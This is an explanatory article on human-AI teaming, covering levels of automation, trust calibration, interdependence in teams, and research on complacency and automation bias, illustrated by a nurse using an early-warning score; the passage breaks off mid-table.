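# Human-AI teaming and over-reliance: how crews that depend on automated systems gain strength and become fragile

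## People supervising machines: the basic terms

A human-AI team consists of one or more people and one or more AI systems whose tasks depend on each other and serve a common goal. Such teams fly aircraft, monitor hospital patients, run power plants and write software. In many teams, the machine does much of the moment-to-moment work while a person, called the supervisor, monitors it and may correct, override or stop it. Researchers first studied this arrangement with autopilots and remotely operated machinery, and now study it with AI. Much of their work concerns over-reliance, which is relying on a system where its actual reliability does not justify it, and under-reliance, which is rejecting or ignoring a system that would have given a better result.

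A nurse on a night shift has eight patients. Software reads each patient's pulse, blood pressure, breathing and temperature and combines them into an early-warning score, an estimate of the risk that the patient will soon get seriously worse. The score for a man recovering from surgery is low, but he looks grey and tells her he feels odd. He also takes a beta blocker, a heart drug that holds down his pulse, so his pulse cannot rise much and push up the score as it normally would. The nurse can accept the score and go on to the next bed, or she can examine him and call a doctor.

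### Supervisory control and levels of automation

The nurse is exercising a mild form of supervisory control. This means that a machine acts by itself for a time, while a person sets the goals, watches, and steps in when something goes wrong. *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter of a 2022 US National Academies report on AI in military work, traces the term to a 1934 study of how factory workers divided their tasks. Engineers later applied it to machines. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) used it for vehicles and mechanical arms that a person operates from a distance. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody could yet build a robot able to do one-off jobs on the sea floor alone, so the practical solution was to share the work between a person and a computer.

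One mechanical arm of that period, built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shows how operator and computer shared the work. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator first guided the arm to the nut and stored a short list of commands: grip, turn half a circle, pull. If the arm then met more than a set resistance, the nut was still on the thread, and the program went back and turned it again. If the resistance was lower, the nut was free and the program ended. The operator started the program with one button and watched. The operator could take back control at once by pulling on the control stick or pressing stop, but by then the stick and the arm could be in different positions, and the operator had to correct the mismatch before going on.

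Sheridan and Verplank ranked ten levels of automation by how much the machine does before a person has a say. Later authors usually word them roughly as follows.

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person decides and acts without help |
| 2 | The computer offers a full set of options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
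| 6 | The computer acts unless the person vetoes within a set time |
| 7 | The computer acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | The computer acts, and its program determines whether the person hears of it |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts with no role for the person |

The early-warning score estimates a risk but recommends nothing, so it has no obvious place here. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) covers such cases by splitting a task into four functions, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. On the ward, sensors and software do most of the gathering and analysing, and the nurse does the deciding and acting. If the hospital changed the software so that a high score summoned an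 emergency team directly, the first two functions would stay as they were and the last two would rise several levels. The nurse's job would change from judging patients to watching for wrong summonses. Parasuraman and colleagues make the general point that automation changes what people do and does not simply remove part of it.

*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), the full National Academies report, records three complaints about the levels: that the scales lack a scientific basis, that they fix the division of work permanently, and that they treat people and machines as interchangeable. The committee sides with David Kaber and Mica Endsley, who answer that the scales give an exact meaning to a vague word like "semi-autonomous", that experiments have tied the levels to workload and awareness, and that a level can change from minute to minute. For example, a collision-avoidance system in US fighter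 aircraft leaves the flying to the pilot until a crash into the ground is imminent, and then takes the controls.

That answers the complaint about fixed roles, but the levels are harder to defend as a way to predict behavior. Kaber, who defends them, concedes that models of this kind may fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems. Jamieson and Skraaning agree in their reply to him, and they want research to move from artificial set-ups to real operating environments. The levels are therefore a good way to describe a design, but knowing the level does not tell an engineer what a nurse will do on a night shift.

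### Trust and reliance

Suppose the nurse goes on to the next bed. She has then relied on the score, since she left the judgement about the patient to it, but she may not have trusted it. She may have had doubts and no time to act on them. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a widely used review, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. To trust a person or a machine is to expect that it will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you stand to lose if it fails. Trust makes people more likely to rely on a system, but whether they do also depends on their workload, their confidence in their own skill, and the effort of switching the system on. People may also have to act on a system they distrust, as when a hospital rule obliges the nurse to call a doctor about a high score that she believes is wrong.

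A questionnaire about trust is therefore poor evidence of over-reliance. Lee and See cite a study in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman measured people's general readiness to trust automation. The scale was meant to identify people prone to complacency, which means monitoring a system less than its failure rate and the stakes call for. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with high scores caught 53.4% of its failures and people with low scores caught only 18.7%, the opposite of what the scale should have predicted. Lee and See suggest, only as an idea worth testing, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do.

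Parasuraman and Riley proposed four terms for the behaviour itself in 1997, and the field still uses them. Use means voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse means over-reliance on automation, not use for malicious purposes, which is the word's common meaning in writing about AI risk. Disuse, or under-reliance, means neglecting or underusing automation. Abuse means that designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the effects on the people who work with it, who are left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. A hospital would be abusing automation if it cut its night staff because it had bought the score, without finding out whether one nurse could still check eight patients. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so an error that looks like the nurse's may have started with a decision by managers or designers.

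Lee and See give two examples of misuse. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control as it flew them into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when a faulty navigation system let the ship drift until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

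False alarms are a common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley, and often arise because the people who set the alarm threshold forget how rare the condition is. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 patients are getting seriously worse, and that the software flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It then raises 9 true alarms and 99 false ones. A nurse who answers every alarm finds a patient in trouble only one time in twelve, and will probably stop hurrying to respond.

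### Calibrated trust

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability and leads to misuse; distrust falls short of it and leads to disuse. Calibration involves more than getting a single level of trust right.

Suppose a system is right on 95% of routine cases and 60% of rare ones, and one case in ten is rare. Over 1,000 cases, it gets 855 of the 900 routine cases and 60 of the 100 rare ones right, or 915 in total. A nurse who has worked with it for months may estimate its accuracy at about 91 or 92%. That estimate is correct on average, but it is more than 30 percentage points too high for a rare case like the man on the beta blocker.

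Now suppose the nurse, judging alone, is right on 85% of routine cases and 80% of rare ones. She gets 845 cases right if she never consults the system and 915 if she always follows it. If she follows it on routine cases and uses her own judgement on rare ones, she gets 935 right. The last gain of 20 cases depends entirely on her recognising which kind of case she has, and knowing the system's overall accuracy does not help her do that.

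Lee and See define specificity as the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of the whole system, and resolution as how much trust changes when the system's capability changes. A nurse who sees that a case is unusual and lowers her trust in the system from 95% to 90%, when its actual reliability has dropped to 60%, has some specificity but poor resolution.

Lee and See name three possible sources of better-placed trust: the system's track record (performance), how it works (process), and what its designers built it for (purpose). From the track record alone, the nurse will learn mostly about routine cases, because those are most of what she sees. If the rare cases made up only 20 in 1,000, overall accuracy would rise to 94.3%, and she would learn even less about them from experience. But if she knows that the score depends heavily on the pulse, she can work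 out that a beta blocker will distort the score before she has seen it happen.

### Teammate or tool

Researchers disagree about whether the nurse has a teammate or a tool. The National Academies committee defends "teammate" in its report, drawing on research that defines a team by common goals, assigned roles and members who depend on each other. An infantry soldier relies heavily on a gun, a helmet and a map, but they are not teammates because they have no interdependent part in the work. An AI system can have such a part. The committee also sees no reason why every member must be human or work the way a human does. Armed forces have long worked with animals, and the response to the collapse of a Florida apartment building in 2021 combined people, search dogs and drones. The committee hopes the word will lead designers to use research on human teams, which directs them towards communication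 and mutual back-up, because the need for coordination grows as machines become more capable. It acknowledges that the AI systems of 2022 fell well short of what a good teammate must do.

The committee sets out the objections of the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who fears that users who hear "teammate" will be "misled, deceived, and disappointed". He prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make clear that the machine serves a person's goals and that the person stays in control. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) cites other critics, who complain that the language of collaboration hides the human labour behind AI systems and gives machines credit that belongs to people.

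The two camps disagree less than their heated debate suggests. The committee also wants a human in charge, and rejects the idea that calling a machine a teammate makes it equal to a person. The choice of word still matters in a few places.

Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, treat shared goals as essential to any team, but they list aligning AI agents with human objectives among the field's main unsolved problems, partly because people struggle to say what their objectives are. Suppose the ward's software was fitted to predict deterioration in past records, while the nurse wants this man to survive the night. These aims usually coincide, but the software does not detect when they differ.

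The score also can't be held accountable, whereas a colleague who overlooked a dying patient would have to answer for it. Lou and colleagues, who want AI to be treated as more than a tool, accept that it cannot be entirely responsible for decisions or actions. A nurse who thinks of the score as a second pair of eyes may feel that the responsibility is shared, even though only people can be held responsible.

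People expect good teammates to speak up when they see trouble, so a nurse who thinks of a machine as a teammate may take its silence as reassurance. Choudhuri and colleagues interviewed 22 Microsoft employees and surveyed 1,534, of whom 802 rated the qualities they wanted in an AI system and the rest those they wanted in a human co-worker. Respondents disagreed about whether AI should show warmth, take initiative or take responsibility for outcomes. One interviewee welcomed help in exploring options but added, "I wouldn't want it to make any decision on its own for me." These are stated preferences at one technology company, where most respondents used AI several times a day, and they reveal little about how teams in a hospital ward or a cockpit would perform.

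The committee has the better case on the definition, because people and AI systems can depend on each other's work, and "team" is a fair name for that. Shneiderman worries about how the name affects users. An experiment could test this by giving two groups the same system under different names and seeing which group checks it less.

### From autopilots to AI agents

Most of these terms come from work on machines with a narrow job. An autopilot holds a heading, a height or a speed, and its makers can describe its modes, and many of its failures, in a manual. Supervising AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions, is different. Lou and colleagues describe agents that plan and carry out many steps, revise their own work and take on tasks with ambiguous requirements. Their output may be an essay, a program or a plan, with no single correct version to check it against. Agents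 also fail in ways nobody has listed in advance. One of the Microsoft interviewees credited an AI tool with finding unusual cases that people normally miss, but also caught it suggesting a quick patch over a real solution.

An agent may also pass through several levels of automation within one task, suggesting a change at one step and making it at the next. The calculation with 95% and 60% becomes harder with an agent, because someone must first sort the cases into routine and rare and count the errors in each. A hospital could do that for the early-warning score from its own records. When an agent writes a different program each day, the supervisor often has to judge the type of case and the quality of the answer together, from a fluent text that may give little sign of how the system arrived at it.

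## Interdependence and why organisations build on it

Members of a group are interdependent when how well one does a job depends on what another does. This distinguishes a team from people who merely share an employer. Organisations deliberately build in interdependence because people and machines that depend on each other can do work that none of them could do alone. But the members then have to coordinate, and one member's mistake can spoil another's work.

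### Pooled, sequential and reciprocal work

The sociologist James D. Thompson described three patterns of interdependence in his 1967 book *Organizations in Action*, and researchers still sort teams by them.

In pooled interdependence, each member adds something to a common result without exchanging work with the others, as when nurses each look after their own eight patients. If one nurse does badly, the ward does badly, but her colleagues can carry on. In sequential interdependence, one member's output is another's input, as when a ground crew has to fuel and load an airliner before the pilots can leave. In reciprocal interdependence, work passes back and forth. When two pilots land in bad weather, one handles the controls while the other reads out speeds and heights, talks to the tower and watches for mistakes. Each call can change what the flying pilot does, which in turn changes what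 the other pilot has to check.

Each pattern needs its own kind of coordination, according to Thompson's claims as compiled in *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019). Pooled work needs only common rules, such as having every nurse fill in the same chart. Sequential work needs a schedule. Reciprocal work needs mutual adjustment, in which members keep changing what they do in response to each other. Thompson held that organisations group jobs to keep coordination costs down. They first put reciprocally dependent jobs together in a small group with some freedom to run itself, such as a cockpit crew. Then they place sequential jobs next to each other and leave the rest to standard rules.

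Thompson also expected organisations to judge the three kinds of work differently. In pooled work, they would check whether people follow the rules, and in scheduled work, whether people meet their quotas. Where members adjust to each other, they would judge each member by how much confidence the others express in that member. Confidence is an awkward test for a machine, because people can judge its average reliability correctly and still trust it too much in rare cases.

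Later researchers added intensive interdependence, in which all the members work on a problem together at the same time. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 54 experiments on human-AI teams into the four types and found no pooled teams. Most of the papers paired one person with one AI system. The AI was an adviser in 32 of the experiments and a manager in two, and in 18 the person's job included accepting or rejecting a recommendation. One researcher did all the sorting, so the counts are rough, but much of the research on "teams" has evidently studied people who receive advice from an AI.

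AI agents can make it unclear who counts as a member. An agent that writes software may start a dozen helper agents and collect their results. *Harder Than the Task* (2026), which labels the tasks in AI benchmarks by Thompson's types, treats such helpers as part of the agent's own work and counts only dependence between distinct actors. That seems right for a programmer who supervises the agent, because she deals with one member however many helpers it starts. She may, however, find it harder to tell which helper made a mistake.

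### One-way dependence and redundancy

Thompson's types rank interdependence but do not measure it, and they don't reveal which member depends more on the other. Victor and Blackburn (1987), in *Interdependence*, tried to repair this with an index of dependence. They split the results that matter to a member into three parts. One part, R, depends only on what the member does. Another, F, depends only on what the other member does. The last, B, depends on whether their actions match. The index is

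D = (F² + B²) / (R² + B² + F²)

and runs from 0 for complete independence to 1 for complete dependence.

Victor and Blackburn give the example of a sales manager and a credit manager considering an order from a customer who may not pay. The sales manager earns a commission worth 5 points if the credit manager approves the order, and nothing else affects her result. Her index is 25/25, or 1. The credit manager loses 4 points by approving a risky customer and gains 2 by agreeing with the sales manager, so his index is 4/(16 + 4), or 0.2. Victor and Blackburn print 0.33, which is the result if the points are not squared. With either figure, she depends on him completely and he depends on her only a little.

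The same one-sided dependence is common between people and machines. If sensors supply all the readings for the early-warning score, the nurse depends on the software, but it does not depend on her. If she counts each patient's breaths and types in the number, the dependence runs both ways, and a careless count will spoil the score she later relies on. A designer who sees only the nurse's dependence on the software will spend the budget on the software and none on making breaths easier to count.

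Redundancy means that more than one member can do the same job, so the work continues if one of them fails. Two nurses who can each examine the man recovering from surgery are redundant for that step, and neither needs the other to do it. Organisations usually want some interdependence because it lets them do more, and some redundancy because people and equipment sometimes fail.

### The argument for interdependent teams

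The organisational case for interdependence rests on four premises drawn from experience with human teams. Some hold up better than others when one member is a machine.

The simplest premise behind interdependence is that some tasks are too big for any one member. A nurse, for example, can't watch the pulse of every patient on a ward all night, but software can. Size alone justifies adding members, but organisations benefit from making them interdependent only when the job can't be divided into separate pieces. A hospital with too many patients could hire more nurses and give each of them fewer beds, which is pooled work.

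A better reason to accept the effort of coordination is that team members have different information. On the ward, the software has the readings from the past six hours, and the nurse can see that the man looks grey and hear him say that he feels odd. Together they have more information than either has alone, provided it passes between them. The nurse can read the software's score on a screen, but her observation never reaches the software unless someone has built a way to enter it.

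Members can also catch each other's errors, but how much this helps depends on how the organisation connects them. Suppose the software misses 10 of every 100 patients who are getting worse, a nurse on her own rounds misses 20, and they miss patients for unrelated reasons. If either can call the doctor, a patient goes unnoticed only when both miss the signs, so the pair misses 2 in 100, fewer than either would alone. Now suppose the nurse examines only the patients whom the software flags, and calls the doctor only if she agrees with it. The software flags 90 of the 100 and she recognises 72 of those, so the pair misses 28, more than either would alone, although their abilities haven't changed.

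It is also generous to assume that team members' errors are unrelated, and a second member who misses the same cases as the first adds little. A nurse who judges patients largely by their pulse, for example, will miss the man on the beta blocker for the same reason the software does.

The last premise is that roles can shift when plans fail. The organisational psychologist Karl Weick studied a forest fire at Mann Gulch in Montana, where a crew of firefighters stopped working as a group and most of them died. Weick argued that in a resilient group, each person keeps the whole group in mind and so can take over a role that someone else has left. Machines fit this description badly. If the ward's computers crash, the nurse can take readings by hand and add up a score on paper, though not for eight patients at once. If an emergency calls the nurse away, the software can't examine anyone. Some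 fighter aircraft can take control from the pilot just before they would hit the ground, but in most present teams the person backs up the machine and not the other way round. The organisation therefore depends on the person having kept the skill and knowing what the machine was doing when it stopped.

A machine easily adds capacity and information, but it adds error-checking only in a suitable arrangement, and it adds little flexibility. An organisation that expects all four benefits because its human teams provide them is likely to be disappointed in a crisis, when it needs error-checking and flexibility.

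### Evidence from flight decks and cockpits

The best-known evidence that interdependent crews can be very reliable comes from US Navy aircraft carriers. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* recounts how a political scientist, a psychologist and a physicist from the University of California, Berkeley, began in 1984 to study organisations that do dangerous work every day with few accidents. Researchers now call these high-reliability organisations. The three also studied an electricity grid and air traffic control, but the carriers puzzled them most.

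An aircraft carrier launches and lands aircraft on a short moving deck, among running engines, fuel and live weapons. Many of the crew are about 20 years old. Half of the officers leave each year, and almost the whole crew changes about every forty months. The ships still work well, although Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, found that nobody on or off the ship knows the content and order of every task. The manuals cover single tasks in detail but seldom explain how to fit them together.

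Rochlin and colleagues credit several habits. Senior petty officers with long service move between similar ships and bring their knowledge with them. New people arrive a few at a time, even during a deployment, so there are always others to teach them, and nearly everyone aboard is both teaching and learning. Authority also changes with the situation. On paper the ship has a steep hierarchy, but during flight operations the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has a duty to stop all flights if they see a danger, without asking anyone first. Superiors may criticise the decision afterwards, but they do not punish a sailor for being wrong, so crew members can act when they think they see someone else's error.

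The researchers think high turnover helps. An organisation with stable staff and a fixed routine tends to relax its vigilance, they argue, while on a carrier young officers keep questioning procedures and old chiefs keep defending them. Adding automation could easily make a workplace such as a ward less vigilant, because software does the same thing every night and leaves one fewer colleague who might question it.

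Interdependence on a carrier also takes a lot of practice. Rochlin and colleagues followed one ship whose preparation period was cut by two weeks to save money. Its crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise at sea, where the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher. This is one case and rests on the observers' judgement, but it fits what they saw on a new carrier, whose crew had much to learn before serious flying could begin.

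In *Collective Mind in Organizations*, Weick and Roberts (1993) used the same flight decks to explain how crew members work together. Each person does part of the work (contributing), keeps in mind how the parts connect (representing), and adjusts their own part to suit the joint work (subordinating). People can do all this with more or less care, or "heed", and Weick and Roberts argue that errors fall as heed rises. The early-warning score contributes, but it has no information about the rest of the ward, so it will raise an alarm about a mild fever while the nurse is in the middle of a resuscitation. Designers can supply some of the missing heed in advance, for example by ranking alarms, but only for situations they have thought of.

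In these studies, the researchers chose organisations because they were succeeding. Without failing carriers for comparison, nobody can tell which habits made the difference. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that flight operations are only one part of a carrier's work and may not represent the whole ship. According to Flight Safety Australia, 776 US naval aircraft were destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015, but those are totals, not rates per flight. In the years after the Second World War, the Navy also introduced the angled deck, a new optical landing system and radar control of approaches. Teamwork may deserve some of the credit, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

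Airlines came to similar ideas through accidents. In 1978 a United Airlines DC-8 ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain worked on a landing-gear problem. The other crew members knew that fuel was low but failed to get the urgency across to him. Airlines responded to crashes of this kind with crew resource management, training in which captains learn to invite challenges and share out the work, and junior members learn to speak up until someone answers. Salas, Burke and colleagues (2001), in *Team Training in the Skies*, reviewed 58 accounts of such training. Crews generally liked it, learned from it and behaved differently afterwards, but the reviewers could not establish whether it made flying safer, because accidents are so rare that an effect on them is hard to detect.

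The training also depends on crew members being able to tell whether a warning has been understood, an ability that machines mostly lack. A first officer who gets no reply from the captain can rephrase the warning. A conventional alarm keeps sounding, or stops when somebody presses a button, whether or not that person has understood it.

*Structural Interdependence in Teams* (Courtright et al., 2015) pooled earlier studies of ordinary work teams and distinguished task interdependence, in which members need each other to do the work, from outcome interdependence, in which they share goals and rewards. Task interdependence was linked to performance mainly through how members went about the work, and outcome interdependence mainly through how well they got on. An AI system can take part in task interdependence, but it is hard to see how it could take part in outcome interdependence, because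 a shared bonus or disgrace means nothing to software.

### Joint activity and Coactive Design

The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed joint activity theory to explain what members must provide for each other if interdependent work is to succeed. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theory's three main requirements. Common ground is the knowledge and assumptions that the members share. Interpredictability means each can anticipate what the others will do. Directability means each can change what the others are doing when conditions change. All three requirements assume that everyone is willing to put in the effort.

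Two pilots on an approach have common ground when both know they are landing on the left-hand runway and each expects the other to call for the landing gear at a certain point. If the tower switches them to the right-hand runway, either can stop the other's preparations and start new ones. Common ground can also break down without anyone noticing. If a sensor slips off a patient's finger and the monitor keeps showing the last good reading, the nurse will think it is current. A human colleague who had stopped watching the patient would probably say so.

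How much of this a team needs depends on how closely people use the system. Attig and colleagues contrast someone who asks a chatbot for an email and sends it unchanged with someone who criticises each draft and asks for another. The second person's work is far more interdependent with the same software. They also turned the theory into a questionnaire about how cooperative a partner seems, and tested it on 409 people who played a card game, used a language model or worked with a decision-support system. The ratings distinguished better partners from worse ones, but they measure the user's impression, and a system can make a good impression while giving bad advice.

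People's expectations of a partner can matter as much as the partner's skill. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), a human expert secretly controlled a supposed AI teammate. Teams with this teammate did worse overall than all-human teams, though not significantly so on easy tasks, and gained less from experience. The experiment was small, and the expert may have behaved differently while posing as a machine. Still, joint activity theory would predict this result if people find it harder to anticipate a partner they believe is an AI.

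In *Coactive Design*, Matthew Johnson and colleagues (2014) turned these ideas into a method for engineers. The method starts from how team members depend on one another, whereas many designers start by giving the machine the tasks it does well and the person the rest. Coactive Design requires each member to be observable, predictable and directable, meaning that the others can see what that member is doing and what state it is in, plan around what it will do next, and influence it. These requirements apply to people as well as machines, so the software must also be able to register what the nurse has done.

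The method's main tool is a table that lists the work step by step. A simple one for the night ward could look like this.

| Step | Who can do it | Who can help, and how | What each must see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the readings | Sensors; the nurse by hand | The nurse, by refitting a loose sensor | Nurse: which readings are old or missing. Software: her hand readings |
| Work out the score | Software; the nurse on paper, slowly | The nurse, by entering the beta blocker | Nurse: which readings drive the score. Software: the drug list |
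| Notice that he looks ill | The nurse | Software, by pointing out a change in his readings | Nurse: the trend over the night. Software: her note that he looks grey |
| Decide whether to call a doctor | The nurse | Software, by warning that the score is unreliable for him | Nurse: the reason for the warning. Software: what she decided |
| Check him again | The nurse; sensors in part | Software, by reminding her | Nurse: when the check is due. Software: whether she has done it |

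In the second row, the software can work out the score by itself, so a designer who was only dividing up tasks would assign it the whole step. But the column for help shows that the nurse can improve the result, because she knows about the beta blocker. From this the designer can derive three requirements. The screen has to show how heavily the score depends on the pulse (observability), the nurse has to know that a beta blocker will make the score too low (predictability), and she needs a way to enter the drug so that the software corrects the score or marks it as doubtful (directability). In the third row, only the nurse can notice that the man looks ill, so if she stops going to his bed, nobody does that step.

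Robot builders still use the approach. Calvert's (2026) dissertation on robots that open doors and carry objects, *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots*, lists Coactive Design among its foundations and includes observability, predictability and directability among twenty desirable features of such a system. Adoption by engineers suggests that the method is practical, but does not show that teams designed this way have fewer accidents.

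The National Academies committee reaches similar conditions from the human side. It judges that human-AI teams will not outperform people or AI systems working alone unless the people can understand and predict the system, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions with its input, and control it in time. Both lists are demanding, and each item takes attention. The table above gives the nurse five things to look at for one patient, and she has eight patients. If a designer makes everything observable, the nurse may have no time to watch the patient himself. Someone also has to know the steps beforehand to draw up such a table. That is reasonable for a ward or a door, but much less so for an AI agent that plans its own steps and may change them from one day to the next.

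### Lawless's theory

William Lawless, of Paine College in Georgia, argues that a good team can't be broken into separate parts, as it is in a Coactive Design table. He sets out a mathematical theory of interdependence in *Toward a Physics of Interdependence for Autonomous Human-Machine Systems* (2022) and *The Symmetry of Interdependence in Human–AI Teams* (2025). Its main claims are that nobody can understand a team as the sum of its individuals, that redundant members reduce interdependence, and that a team trades structure off against performance.

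The third claim has a formula, which in the 2022 version reads

Δ(structure) × Δ(performance) ≈ C

Structure covers the members' roles, skills and communication, and how they fit together. Δ stands for uncertainty, which Lawless measures as entropy. Physicists use entropy to measure disorder, and information theorists use it to measure unpredictability. The first term is the uncertainty in the entropy that the team's structure produces, and the second is the uncertainty in the entropy that its performance produces. C is a constant, which the 2025 version sets to 1.

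The formula is based on the idea that a team has limited energy. A crew whose members fit well uses little of it holding itself together, so it has more left for the job than a crew that argues about who does what. Lawless calls this "squeezing" the structure and compares it to a hurricane, which is most powerful when its centre is small and tight. If C is 1, reducing the structure term from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the performance term from 2 to 4.

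This picture of good and bad crews is plausible, but the formula does not quite express it. Lawless reads a larger performance term as better performance, but it means greater uncertainty about performance. A surgical team whose results range from brilliant to disastrous has very uncertain performance, but that does not make it a good team. To justify his reading, Lawless still needs to show that well-fitted teams turn their uncertainty into output, and the hurricane example does not show this.

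The formula deliberately resembles Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. Lawless calls his model "quantum-like" and compares the members of a team to entangled particles, which physicists cannot describe fully one at a time. Part of this doesn't require quantum physics, because ordinary information theory also allows a whole to differ from the sum of its parts. If each of two pilots is equally likely to turn left or right, each choice carries one bit of uncertainty. The pair carries two bits if they choose independently, but only one if they always turn the same way as each other.

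Lawless goes further and claims that the joint entropy of a fully interdependent team falls to zero. Entangled particles can have zero joint entropy while each particle alone remains uncertain, but in ordinary probability a pair is never less uncertain than either of its members. Measuring a crew that broke this rule would provide striking support for the theory, but Lawless offers other kinds of evidence.

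One piece comparing Boeing and SpaceX argues that Boeing had become a top-down organisation with redundant staff, while SpaceX was highly interdependent. It calculates that SpaceX earned about 1.6 times as much per employee, but the figures come from different years (2024 for Boeing, 2022 for SpaceX), and it includes no measure of interdependence at either company. The firms also differ in age, size, products and leadership, any of which could explain the gap.

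Other evidence concerns whole countries, not teams. Lawless reports that, across about a dozen countries, the United Nations' Human Development Index correlates with income per head at 0.92, with economic freedom at 0.92 and with an index of low corruption at 0.81. The development index includes income, so the first correlation is partly built in. He then compares estimated ratios of soldiers killed in two wars with the advantages that freer countries have on such indices. The average advantage, 5.68, is close to his ratio for Ukraine, and the sum of the advantages, 28.39, falls within his range for Israel. He uses the average for one war and the sum for the other, which gives the theory two chances to fit, and he gives no reason, fixed in advance, for choosing either.

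*Interdependent Autonomous Human–Machine Systems*, another of his papers, follows the same pattern, with case studies of company mergers and spin-offs and correlations across countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Such evidence can suggest a theory, but testing it would need crews that do the same task with different degrees of interdependence, and a way to measure both terms of the formula while they work.

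The claim that a team is more than the sum of its members is much better founded than the formula. The National Academies committee, which Lawless often cites, also holds that a team's performance can't be broken down into individual performances. But a team can be more than a sum and still be analysed. The nurse and the software missed 2 patients in one arrangement and 28 in another. Neither number is a sum or an average of their separate error rates, but both can be worked out from those rates and how the two are connected. Lawless may be right that some human crews have a chemistry that no table captures, but analysing a team in terms of its parts is quite informative when the team is a nurse and an early-warning score.

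His claim about redundancy is partly true by definition, because nobody depends on one member alone if a second can do everything the first can. Lawless concludes that redundant members also make teams perform worse, and superfluous staff can get in each other's way. But a member who looks superfluous on an ordinary day may catch a rare failure. Rochlin and colleagues list redundancy among the reasons aircraft carriers are reliable. Lawless's own main case, the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, also counts against his conclusion. By his account, Uber had disconnected the safety systems that Volvo built into the car, which raised the risk by removing a backup. A hospital that followed his advice might decide that the score had made one of its two night nurses redundant. Cutting that nurse would save a salary and do no harm on most nights, but it would remove a backup for the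 rare night when the score fails.

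## Over-reliance: complacency and automation bias

A nurse backs up an early-warning score only if she looks for trouble in patients it has not flagged and questions some of its alarms. People who supervise automated systems can fail at this through complacency, which means monitoring the system too little, or through automation bias, which means using its output in place of their own search for evidence.

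Complacency is about where a person's attention goes over time. If all the scores are low and the nurse stays at her desk for three hours, she may be monitoring her patients too little, which is complacency even if they are all well. Automation bias is about how a person reaches a decision. The nurse may stand at the bedside of the man recovering from surgery, look at his grey face, and still write "stable" because his score is low.

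Automation bias can produce errors of omission or commission. Skitka, in *Automation*, the final report of a NASA-funded project, defines an omission error as failing to notice a problem because an automated aid has not detected it. A commission error is following an aid's wrong instruction or warning without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. Missing the man with the low score would be an omission error. It would be a commission error if the nurse summoned the emergency team because a loose sensor had produced a high score for a patient who was sitting up eating breakfast.

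An omission error can happen because the nurse stopped looking or because the nurse looked but deferred to the score, and the error alone isn't enough to tell which. Researchers long studied complacency and automation bias separately, but the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) proposes a single attention-based model for both.

### Steady automation and missed failures

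*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the founding experiment on complacency. Forty participants used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch the malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's detection rate stayed either high or low for some participants, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

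After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. But when Parasuraman and colleagues removed the tracking and fuel tasks, leaving only monitoring, people caught failures very efficiently and the pattern of reliability made no difference.

People could therefore see the failures well when they had nothing else to do. The 2010 review likewise finds complacency when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention. A nurse watching one patient is close to the condition in which people did well, whereas a nurse with eight patients has many tasks competing for attention.

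The constant group also included people whose automation was consistently poor, so consistency seems to matter as well as good performance. People in the other group were reminded every ten minutes that the automation could fail. Most organisations understandably buy the most consistent system they can find, which puts their staff in the same position as the group that did worse.

### Wrong advice with the right answer on the same screen

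Skitka worked with Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center to test whether people with an automated aid miss things they would have caught without one. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a target centred with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges moved into a red zone. Half the students also had an aid that announced these events and displayed what to do.

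Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Skitka had told the students that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The gauges and map were on the same screen as the aid, so the students could check it with little more than a glance.

The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18 of the same six. (The report's discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65%, but an average of 2.44 misses works out to 59%.) The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

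Even so, the students with the aid did better overall. The table breaks down their average number of correct responses. The figures for the twelve events where the aid failed are calculated from the error counts and the totals.

| Events | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
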